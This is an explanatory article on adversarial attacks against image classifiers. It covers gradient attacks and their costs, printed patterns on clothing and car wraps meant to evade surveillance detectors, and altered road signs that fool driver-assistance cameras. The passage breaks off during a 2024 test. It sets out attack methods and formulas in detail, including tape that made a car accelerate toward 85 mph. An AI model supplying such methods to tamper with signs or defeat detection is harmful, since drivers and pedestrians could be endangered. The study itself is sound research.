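# Steering AI classifiers with crafted patterns, and what attack and defence cost

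## How a crafted pattern changes a classifier's answer, and how to count the costs

Adversarial machine learning is the study of models that someone is trying to fool. That person may give a trained model an input designed to produce a wrong answer, or plant altered examples in the training data beforehand. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter has two labels, while an image-recognition model may have a thousand. Whoever makes the deceptive pattern is called the attacker, and whoever trains or runs the classifier is called the defender. The terms are morally neutral, and attackers include artists who want to keep their pictures out of training sets and people who would rather not appear in a camera's records.

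Attacks on classifiers are older than today's neural networks. Spammers were already padding their emails with innocent words when Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled the contest as a game in which both sides incur costs. Work on images took off after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a change too small for a person to see could make a network misread a picture. They called such pictures adversarial examples. The existence of these attacks is no longer disputed, but it is still unclear whether they cost less than the defences against them, whether a defender can train against every kind of alteration, and whether more accurate classifiers are easier or harder to manipulate.

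### A linear classifier with 10,000 pixels

A classifier receives its input as a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel), computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Every possible image is a point in a space with one axis per pixel, and the labels divide this space into regions. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines the decision boundary between two labels as the set of points where their scores are equal. An attacker searches for a small change that moves a given image across a boundary.

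The length of that path depends on its direction. We can see why with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose the classifier takes greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, each a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and outputs "pedestrian" when the score is above zero. Half of its 10,000 weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01. One image has a score of 0.5, so the classifier outputs "pedestrian".

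An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5, and the classifier no longer detects the pedestrian. On the usual scale of 256 grey levels, each pixel has moved by two or three levels.

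If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, so the score typically ends up near 0.49 or 0.51. The crafted change is about 100 times as effective as random noise of the same size, and 100 is the square root of the number of pixels. The attacker needs a crafted change of 0.005 per pixel to bring this image to the boundary. Coin-toss noise would have to be about 0.5 per pixel, half the range from black to white, for a shift of that size to be typical.

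*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) states the first half of this in general form. If the weights have an average magnitude m and the input has n dimensions, a change of ε per dimension, aligned with the weights, moves the score by εmn. The shift grows with n while the change to any one pixel stays fixed. Fawzi and colleagues proved the square-root relation for linear classifiers and extended it to others whose boundaries curve little near the image. They also found that the attacker doesn't need to find the best direction exactly. If the attacker can use only the best combination of k randomly chosen directions out of n, the smallest successful change is about √(n/k) times the minimum. In the example above, an attacker limited to 100 random directions out of 10,000 could still succeed with about ten times the minimum change, or roughly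 0.05 per pixel instead of 0.005.

Experiments on real digits show the same gap. Szegedy and colleagues searched for small changes that would make a model misclassify images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The search ran until the model erred, so accuracy necessarily fell to zero, but the changes had a standard deviation of only about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read, yet the model still classified 51% of them correctly.

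### Measuring the size of a change

"Noise of the same size" needs a definition, and researchers use several, called norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. L2 is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, which is ordinary distance, and L1 is the sum of their absolute values. Three changes to the image above have the same L2 size and very different effects:

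| Change to the image | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.01, aligned with the weights | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Every pixel by 0.01, direction by coin toss | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | about 0.01 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

A perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the limit on how much the attacker may change an input under one of these norms. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software toolkit for such attacks, points out that a larger ε makes a wrong answer more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to spot. A budget can also be so large that results under it are meaningless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, object to a published accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7 because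 an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label.

The choice of norm is an assumption about what the attacker can do in practice. A small L-infinity budget describes faint noise over a whole digital image, but it doesn't describe a sticker well, because a sticker changes a few pixels a lot and need not be invisible.

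### From weights to gradients

Near any given image, a deep network's output has a slope with respect to each pixel. An attacker can use these slopes in place of the weights in the example, since a deep network has no single list of weights on its pixels. The attacker needs the slopes of the loss, the number that training reduces, which is high when the model gives the true label a low probability. The list of these slopes is called the gradient of the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can also compute this one, with about as much computation as running the model forwards and backwards once.

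Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack:

1. Run the image x through the model and compute the loss for its true label y.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Add ε to each pixel whose slope is positive and subtract ε from each pixel whose slope is negative.

In symbols, with θ for the model's weights and L for the loss:

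$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the exact worst case within the budget for a linear classifier and only an approximation for a deep network, but the approximation is good enough to greatly reduce an undefended model's accuracy. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all pure black or white, a maxout network (a type of deep network) misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The budget can be far smaller on photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

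They took these results as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, an explanation that has only partly held up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output changes along straight lines through the input space, and found that an image and its one-step adversarial version do not lie on the same linear piece. The output bends more often in the gradient-sign direction than in a random one. The square-root advantage can survive this, since a surface with many small kinks may still slope one way overall. But the slope measured at the original image becomes less reliable farther from it, and the obvious remedy is to measure it again along the way.

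Projected gradient descent, the repeated-step attack that Mądry and colleagues made the standard test, does that:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Wherever a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
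4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. If compute allows, start again from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

The search could stall at a poor solution because the loss surface has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the peaks, though far apart, had nearly the same height. From these experiments, they conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better, though they acknowledge that isolated higher peaks may exist.

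An older formulation sets no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, 2016) restates the version used by Szegedy and colleagues. Their search minimises a weighted sum of the squared L2 distance from the original image and the loss for the label the attacker wants, then adjusts the weighting until it finds the nearest image that succeeds. This is slower than a fixed-budget attack, but it measures how close the original image is to the classifier's decision boundary.

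### What the attacker knows, and when the attack happens

All of this assumes a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. Lowd and Meek's early paper *Adversarial Learning* objected that perfect knowledge of the classifier is unrealistic, and gave efficient algorithms for learning enough about a linear spam filter to attack it. For neural networks, attackers usually train a substitute model, as OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes. They send chosen inputs to the target, record the labels it returns, train their own model to imitate those labels, and compute adversarial examples on that model. These examples often fool the target too. Hiding the probabilities and returning only the top label therefore protects little, because the attacker has less information but the model still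 misclassifies the same images.

A crafted pattern transfers when it causes errors in a model other than the one it came from. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this happens because classifiers trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in the other. When their maxout network and a much simpler linear-type classifier both misclassified the same altered digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

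Attacks computed on a substitute network can fool the target, but less often than attacks computed on the target itself. The gap depends on how similar the two networks are. Mądry and colleagues attacked a hardened network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using seven gradient steps and changing each pixel by at most 8 grey levels out of 256. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Attacks computed on the network itself cut this to 50.0%, and attacks computed on an independently trained copy, hardened in the same way, cut it to 64.2%. Attacks computed on an ordinary, unhardened copy cut it only to 86.0%.

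Attacks also differ in when they happen. In evasion, the classifier is fixed and the attacker looks for an input that gets past it. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training set so that the model learns something wrong, in some cases a backdoor that activates only when a chosen trigger is present. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio draw this distinction in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), also sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they occur. The distinction matters a good deal for counting costs, because an evader has to craft each deceptive input, or a pattern that works on many, while a poisoner does the work once, before training, and usually without knowing exactly what model will result.

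### Training as a minimum over a maximum

The most direct defence is adversarial training: attack the model throughout its training and teach it the right answers on the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes of at most ε per pixel. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change δ that raises the loss most for a given image and set of weights. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding the weights that make this worst loss, averaged over the data, as low as possible. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch, it runs several steps of projected gradient descent on every example, then adjusts the weights using the altered examples. These extra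 steps multiply the compute needed for every update.

For the linear classifier, the inner maximum can be calculated directly. The worst change of size ε shifts the score by ε times the L1 norm of the weights, which in the example is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. A defender can therefore guarantee the answer for every image whose score is more than 1.0 from zero, but not for any image whose score is closer. For a deep network, the attack run in training gives only a lower bound on the maximum. If a stronger attack would have found a higher loss, the apparent guarantee does not hold.

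Random noise is a poor substitute for the attack because, as in the coin-toss example, most of it cancels. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST. Training on one-step adversarial examples lowered the maxout network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another. The 17.9% figure makes the network look more resistant than it is, because the same one-step method produced both the training and test examples. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on one-step examples with a large budget learn patterns specific to that attack and show no resistance to the repeated-step version.

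The defender has to define S first, because a low value of the formula gives assurance only about the changes S contains. A defender who trains against faint noise therefore has no assurance about stickers.

### What each side pays

The spam experiment by Dalvi and colleagues is still a good example of how to count gains and losses for both attacker and defender. Their filter used naive Bayes, then the standard method, which adds up a log-odds weight for each word. The weight is positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of honest mail. This is a linear classifier with words as inputs instead of pixels. In the simplest scenario, the spammer gains 20 units for each message that gets through and loses 1 unit for each word added, so it is worth adding up to 20 words. The spammer can disguise a message with the fewest added words by starting with those that have the most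 negative weights.

The test data held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 after the spammer added words. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipates the disguise. For each incoming message, it computes the probability that a spammer produced it from some other message at the lowest cost. That filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones, where the original had blocked two. Neither the spammer nor the filter needed more than 5 milliseconds per email.

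This result may understate how much defence costs, because the filter was given the spammer's exact costs and method, while the spammer did not know that the filter had changed. Each side also adapts only once, as Dritsoula and colleagues note. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the game did not settle in the setting with the heaviest penalty for blocking legitimate mail. Words that the spammers overused became suspicious, the spammers dropped them, the words became innocent again, and the filter's performance swung between two values.

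The spammer disguises a message only if the disguise costs less than it gains, and this test does carry over. A defence can therefore succeed by making attacks cost more than they are worth, even if they remain possible. Lowd and Meek likewise assign a cost to each unit of change to each feature, then look for the lowest total cost at which a given message can pass.

For an attacker the costs fall under five heads.

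- **Compute** is mostly the number of gradient calculations. Against the hardened MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, going from 40 calculations per image to 2,000 (twenty restarts of 100 steps) lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%, so fifty times the compute bought about four points.
- **Queries** are the calls that a black-box attacker makes to the target, which its owner may charge for, limit or log.
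- **Labour** is the time of people who can work out how a particular defence functions and design an attack around it, called an adaptive attack.
- **Money** covers the rest, such as printing, equipment and fees.
- **Risk of discovery** appears in the model of Dritsoula and colleagues as a fixed loss on detection, to set against a reward that the attacker may keep even when caught. Their example is a malicious app that earns money until the store removes it.

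The defender's account has different entries.

- **Compute** includes both the extra training and any check that runs on each input afterwards.
- **Data** means collecting and labelling more examples, or verifying the origin of those already in hand.
- **Lost clean accuracy** is the drop in correct answers on unaltered inputs. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, and every user bears that difference, attacked or not.
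- **Filtering** costs something each time it blocks an honest input. Dalvi and colleagues set the penalty for blocking a legitimate email at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the penalty for letting a spam through.
- **Redeployment** is the work of retraining and replacing a model already in service, which Dalvi and colleagues describe as the only remedy then in use against spammers, done by hand each time.

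The resources an attack needs are counted per success, while those a defence needs are counted for covering every input that might arrive. OpenAI says one reason defence is hard is that the model must produce good outputs for every possible input, when it ordinarily works well on only a small part of them. If a defence stops 95% of attempts, an attacker who has 50 independent tries and needs only one to succeed still has a 92% chance. An attacker who must fool one particular camera on one particular day, with only one try, has a 5% chance against the same defence.

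The defender's costs also apply to harmless inputs. In the spam data, a filter examines about six messages for each one that is spam, so any cost per message applies to all six. However, a defender can train a model once and install it in a million devices, while an attacker whose patterns do not transfer must start again for each new target. An attack on a single image and a defence can therefore both be cheap, the defence when measured per user. A comparison of the two has to include how many successes the attacker needs and how many inputs the defender must cover.

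## Printed clothing and car wraps against surveillance cameras

Faint noise works only when each change lands on its intended pixel, and a pattern seen through a camera almost never lines up that well. If the pattern made for the 10,000-pixel linear classifier is shifted one pixel to the left, each change is multiplied by a neighbouring pixel's weight instead of the intended one. Where neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, the pattern then does no better than the coin toss. A pattern worn to fool a surveillance camera must still work after it has moved, turned, shrunk and faded, and patterns that can do this are clearly visible.

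### From noise to a printable pattern

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the limit on how far a pixel may change and limited the area instead. Inside a small disc, the attacker may print anything. Their disc, placed next to a banana, made a well-known image classifier output "toaster". They searched for the patch p that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\big[\log P(\text{toaster} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

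where A pastes the patch into a photograph x at location l, after rotating and resizing it by t. Because the average runs over many photographs, the finished patch does not depend on any one scene. The attacker pays for the search once, and every further use costs only a print.

The averaging comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, who introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) as "expectation over transformation". Each round of the search has four steps:

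1. Draw a batch of viewing conditions at random, such as distance, angle, brightness and camera noise.
2. Render the current pattern under each condition and run the model on the resulting images.
3. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the pattern's own pixels, tracing it back through the rendering.
4. Adjust the pattern and start again with fresh conditions.

Details that help in only one view average out over the rounds, while coarse shapes and strong colours remain. A pattern that must work from many angles has to be more visible than one made for a single angle. Athalye and colleagues used the method to 3D-print a turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs.

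### Pushing a detector below its threshold

Surveillance software usually runs a detector, which locates objects as well as labelling them. YOLOv2, a fast open-source detector, typically divides an image into a 13-by-13 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, 845 in all. Each box has an objectness score, which estimates the probability that it contains any object, and a score for each class, such as person or car. The software discards boxes whose confidence falls below a set threshold and reports the rest. An attacker who wants to hide a person must lower the confidence of every box around that person below the threshold, because a single remaining box counts as a detection.

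Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, did this with a patch that a person holds in front of the body on a piece of cardboard. Their search minimises a sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}}$$

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. L_nps, the non-printability score, sums the distances from each pixel's colour to the nearest colour the printer can produce. L_tv, the total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises fine speckle that would blur on paper or at a distance. The weights α and β set how much hiding power the attacker gives up for a patch that prints well.

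When the three researchers digitally pasted the patch onto each person in their test photographs, YOLOv2 still found about 26% of the people it had found in the unaltered versions. With a square of random noise in the same place, it found about 87%, so most of the effect came from the patch's design rather than from covering part of the body. The team also filmed a printed version, which often worked, but they published no success rate for it. The patch worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design.

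Patterns are harder to make work on cloth than on cardboard because cloth folds and stretches. To account for this, an attacker can print a checkerboard on a shirt, film someone walking in it, and measure from the squares how the fabric deforms in each frame, then apply the same deformations to candidate patterns during the search. Another approach is to repeat the pattern across the garment. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu et al., 2022) presents a texture that can cover a whole garment, so that some working part of it faces the camera from any side.

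### The noRecognition project

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional from Kansas City, spent a year building a system at home that generates patterns for clothes and cars. He says he wants people to be able to opt out of tracking. He presented the project, noRecognition, in August 2026 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas.

Swearingen's search began with attacks on single open-source detectors and grew into a reinforcement learning system. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), the system puts a pattern in front of the detection software, changes the pattern if the software still finds the object, and tries again. The amateur-radio site hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), an admiring summary of the project's research, describes two groups of graphics processors. One group uses gradients from models whose weights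 he has. The other runs evolutionary and reinforcement learning searches and checks whether a pattern transfers between models. The loss includes the two penalties that Thys and colleagues used, for unprintable colours and for speckle.

Telecinco's *Un experto en ciberseguridad crea un estampado para coches* (2026) reports the project's own count of 31.7 million patterns tested. Over a year, that is about one test per second, which is feasible only because the tests are simulations. hamradio.my lists the eleven target models as five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models. Ten are standard published designs. The eleventh is a person detector that Swearingen's project extracted from the firmware of a commercial surveillance camera. It is the most informative target because the attack runs on the weights a working camera uses and does not have to transfer from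 a substitute model.

On that detector, full-coverage garments escaped detection in 148 of 240 simulated trials, or 61.7%. On YOLOv5, a later open-source relative of the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, the rate was 90%. The 240 trials used people who were not in the search's training data, to guard against patterns that work only on the people they were trained on. Sampling error alone gives the 61.7% a margin of about six percentage points either way, and more if several trials used the same person.

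The project also has a control that much of the earlier work lacked. A large garment hides part of the body whatever its design, so Swearingen tests a plain black garment that covers the same area and subtracts its non-detection rate from the pattern's. In hamradio.my's example, a pattern with 65% non-detection would be credited with 55 percentage points if black cloth alone achieved 10%. However, hamradio.my does not give the black garment's score in the 240 trials, and 148 of 240 looks like a raw count before any subtraction. If black cloth had hidden the wearer in 10% of those trials, the pattern would have contributed about 52 points. If it had done so in 40%, the pattern would have contributed about 22.

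### What the simulations leave out

Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* points out that the published scores come from simulated printing and photography, with full access to the models' weights. Each of these conditions favours the attacker. Real dye shifts colours, fabric hangs in folds that no simulation fully captures, and fine detail disappears with distance. A pattern may need different shapes to work at five metres than at fifty, and a search for one that works at both distances can produce a compromise that is weak at each. An operator can also remove the attacker's access to the weights by replacing them in its cameras, at least until someone extracts the new ones.

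TechSpot writes that the system has produced patterns able to defeat all eleven models, which is true only if each model may have its own pattern. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) that beating a single model is "a solved problem for me" and that he is still looking for one pattern that works on many at once. The difference matters on a street because a pedestrian rarely knows which detector a camera runs and may pass several in an hour while wearing the same shirt.

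Per-image rates also overstate how well a garment works against a surveillance camera. Someone who walks past a camera appears in many frames, and one detection may be enough to create a record. If frames were independent, a 61.7% chance of a miss in each would leave a 9% chance of getting through five frames undetected. A 90% chance per frame would leave 59%. Successive frames look alike, so the wearer's true chance is higher than these figures, though still lower than the single-image rate. Repeated tries therefore help the camera here, whereas they helped the attacker in the earlier example with 50 tries.

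Some researchers now design clothing patterns to evade detection throughout a walk, which is what a wearer needs. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, criticise earlier methods for optimising one frame at a time. They optimise their own patterns over sequences that include movement and changes of angle and lighting, which takes more computation.

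### One car and one camera

In the project's public physical test, on Friday 7 August 2026, Swearingen and Donut Media, a motoring channel, drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in one of his patterns past a camera made by Flock Safety. Flock sells number-plate readers that also record a vehicle's make, model and colour, and says it serves more than 5,000 American communities. Swearingen says the camera recorded the car but the software did not detect it. Bitdefender, a security company, notes that a person watching the footage would still see a car. The wrap defeats only the automatic search, though few police forces could go through all their footage by eye.

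The public evidence is weaker than Swearingen's statement after the test that "We proved it was effective." *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, describes one test on one camera, with no independent audit, raw logs or complete video published. Donut Media said at the time that it would release footage in the following weeks, but establishing what the software recorded requires the camera's logs, not footage of a car driving past.

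A test of a wrap also needs a comparison, because a missing alert means little unless the same camera would have flagged the same car without the wrap. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* mentions that the town of Roseville, California, found its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. Reading a plate is harder than finding a car, so the figure doesn't apply directly to car detection, but it shows that these systems fail even when nobody is trying to fool them. Ten passes with the wrap and ten without, all logged, would reveal more about Flock's cameras than another million simulations.

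The 61.7% and 90% figures are for people in simulated clothing, while the Yaris test used a real car and camera. However, one pass is not enough to calculate a success rate, and a success with a stiff vinyl wrap on a car does not show that a soft hoodie would work on a person.

A wrap may even make a car easier to trace. *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026) cites a 2024 company presentation on Flock's "Vehicle Fingerprint", which lets police search for a car by its decals, bumper stickers and roof racks when they lack a full plate. If a single camera on a route detects the wrapped Yaris, the wrap gives investigators a much more specific description to search for than "small grey Toyota".

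### Price of a hoodie, price of an update

The attack is cheap for the buyer. Centrum.cz reports that a noRecognition hoodie costs about 1,750 Czech crowns, or a little over 80 US dollars. Developing the attack was expensive. It took a year of skilled work, as well as computing and whatever effort went into getting a detector out of a camera, but Swearingen can spread those costs over many buyers. He asked for $5,000 on Kickstarter to pay for fabric, cameras and compute, and Auto.cz's *Jde zmást dopravní kamery legálně?* (2026) later put the campaign's total at nearly $80,000.

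Published code lets others skip most of the research needed to make a pattern. The artist Simon Weckert released a shirt in 2026 with a pattern he trained using free code from Hu et al. On his site, Weckert demonstrates it on a generic open-source version of YOLO and makes no claim about any government system, since outsiders have no way to test one. Published code doesn't make it easier to find out whether a pattern works on a particular camera, and for a wearer with something at stake, that may be harder than making the pattern.

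RAND, an American research organisation, examined attacks that hide objects from military detectors and concluded that they pose less risk than academic work implies. The attacks require a great deal of knowledge about the target, and cheaper methods that involve no adversarial pattern often work better. Swearingen's black control garment is one such cheap method, which is another reason its score would be useful.

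The defender's simplest response is to collect or simulate images of people and cars in the new patterns, label them correctly and retrain the detector. For one known pattern this is a small job, a narrow version of adversarial training. Deploying the new model is harder. The Israeli report *השיטה שהופכת אנשים ל"בלתי נראים" למצלמות מעקב*, from Srugim, calls updating millions of installed cameras complex and expensive but gives no figure. Some operators will be paying for updates anyway. Centrum.cz cites a 2025 Czech public tender for traffic cameras that includes regular updates to the recognition algorithms. Under such a contract, the operator can get resistance to a new pattern in an update it has already bought, so the extra cost is mainly the retraining.

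An operator could also lower the confidence threshold without retraining anything. On the noRecognition site, a person in an ordinary T-shirt scores 0.89 and the threshold is 0.25, so a printed shirt has to lower that score by at least 0.64. With a threshold of 0.10, the system would detect some wearers who now go undetected, but it would also label more lamp posts and shadows as people. Staff would have to handle those false alarms every day, whether or not anyone in a patterned shirt walked by.

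A more ambitious defence is to add a second kind of sensor. RAND recommends combining data from different sensors, and a shirt printed for visible light does not change the wearer's heat signature. But Zhu, Zeng and colleagues have already designed clothing to evade detectors that combine visible and thermal images (*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*). The extra sensor makes the clothing harder to produce, but the operator has to buy hardware for every camera it wants to protect.

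### Secrecy and expiry

Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet because camera operators could train their classifiers on them. He also sells patterns that he makes for one customer and never publishes, at a higher price. A defence against one of these does not necessarily work against the next, though patterns from the same generator may be similar enough for one defence to cover many of them.

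Keeping patterns secret has two weaknesses. Wearing a pattern in front of a camera gives the operator a picture of it, so the secret lasts only until someone looks at the footage and wonders why the software missed a person. Withholding the best patterns also prevents outsiders from testing them, so nobody else can check the project's strongest claims.

A pattern can also stop working even if the defender does nothing to resist it. The artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University, using make-up and hair to block the Viola-Jones face detector, which was then in wide use. That detector passes an image through 20 to 25 stages, each of which checks for an expected arrangement of light and dark, such as dark eye sockets on either side of a lighter nose bridge. Harvey reversed these contrasts until the detector rejected the face at one of the stages.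 In *CV Dazzle*, he reports testing five looks against four versions of the detector. The first look blocked all but the version for faces in profile, and the other four looks blocked every version.

Security systems replaced Viola-Jones with neural networks between about 2013 and 2016, and Harvey has advised against the five looks since 2016. The 2010 designs therefore lasted between three and six years. The fifth look, which the *New York Times* commissioned in December 2013, lasted at most about three and may have been obsolete in security systems almost from the start. Nothing in Harvey's account suggests that the industry changed detectors because of make-up, so the defence was a by-product of the upgrade. Harvey designed two new looks for neural networks in 2020, but face recognition has become harder to fool. Borsukiewicz et al. (2026) observe that current systems use the whole face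 and that earlier work found them highly robust to local changes, such as hiding the most informative pixels.

When people say CV Dazzle has stopped working, Harvey answers that it was always a technique that requires a new design for each algorithm. Swearingen's system automates this redesign, and he says it now generates new patterns every minute. But someone who bought a hoodie last year still has the old pattern and can't know when the street cameras were updated.

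## Altered road signs and driver-assistance systems

A road sign is easier to attack than a shirt because it is flat, rigid and fixed in place, and the attacker can alter it once and leave. However, a car photographs the sign many times as it approaches, and how the car combines those images affects whether the attack works at least as much as the quality of the pattern does.

### Stickers on a stop sign

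*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers attacked two classifiers they had built themselves, so they had access to the weights. Neither classifier was in a car. LISA-CNN sorts pictures of American signs into 17 types, with 91% accuracy on its test set. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and reaches 95.7% accuracy.

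Like the makers of printed patches, the researchers averaged their search over many viewing conditions, but they took some of these from photographs of real signs instead of simulating them all. They used a mask to confine the changes to small areas. To place the mask, they first searched the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the changes in a few places. They then searched only those places and produced black and white stickers that resemble graffiti, which most drivers ignore.

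In the laboratory, the researchers photographed the stickered stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. LISA-CNN labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car that started about 250 feet away and drove at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame, and LISA-CNN labelled 84.8% of those frames "Speed Limit 45". Similar stickers made for GTSRB-CNN succeeded in 80% of the laboratory positions and 87.5% of the frames from the car. Without stickers, LISA-CNN recognised the stop sign every time.

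Some attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%. Eykholt and colleagues had also cropped each picture by hand so that the sign lined up with the images used in the search. With looser, partly random crops, LISA-CNN gave the attacker's chosen label in 70% of cases and GTSRB-CNN in 60%, though they still gave a wrong label of some kind in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

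In a moving car, images aren't cropped by hand, so a detector has to find the sign first. Another group tested the altered signs on ordinary detectors, using data that Eykholt's team shared, and found that the signs did not fool them (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). By December 2017, however, Eykholt and several of the same colleagues had extended their method to the YOLO detector.

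### Two inches of tape

In 2020, the security company McAfee published the results of 18 months of work on attacks of this kind, including tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both cars had cameras from Mobileye, a supplier whose systems were then in more than 40 million vehicles. McAfee's researchers designed stickers to fool their own webcam classifier, then showed the cars a 35 mph sign with the stickers on it, and the cars displayed a limit of 85 mph. The display still read 85 after the researchers had reduced the stickers to a single strip of black tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3.

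The tape makes a 3 look more like an 8, so the attack is closer to forging a sign than to adding noise that only a machine would misread. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not notice the change, but anyone who misread it would probably make the same mistake as the camera.

The misreading could also change the car's speed. When the tester double-tapped a lever to engage cruise control, the car set its target speed to 85 mph and began to accelerate. The tester braked well before the car reached that speed. McAfee believes this worked only with the first version of that cruise-control feature.

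Tesla stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. In testing that McAfee calls "very limited", a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera did not appear to make the mistake. Mobileye said its newer versions handle such signs. Neither Mobileye nor Tesla announced plans to fix the older system. The attacker's materials cost a few cents, but the owner of a 2016 car could get the improved camera only by buying another car.

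*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported consistently fooling a commercial car's sign reader with signs made without access to the reader's model. These tests show that production cars can be vulnerable, but they cover too few car models to establish how common the problem is.

### Thirty combinations on a rooftop

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) set out to measure that in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They chose the three published attacks that could hide a sign from a detector and had transferred between models in physical tests. These were the detector version of Eykholt's method (RP2), SIB and FTE. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt all three. They ran the attacks on two open detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed the resulting patterns.

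Wang and colleagues do not disclose which four cars they tested, but all were 2023 or 2024 models from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits and one read both, making five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two source models, these pairings gave 30 combinations. The team tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park.

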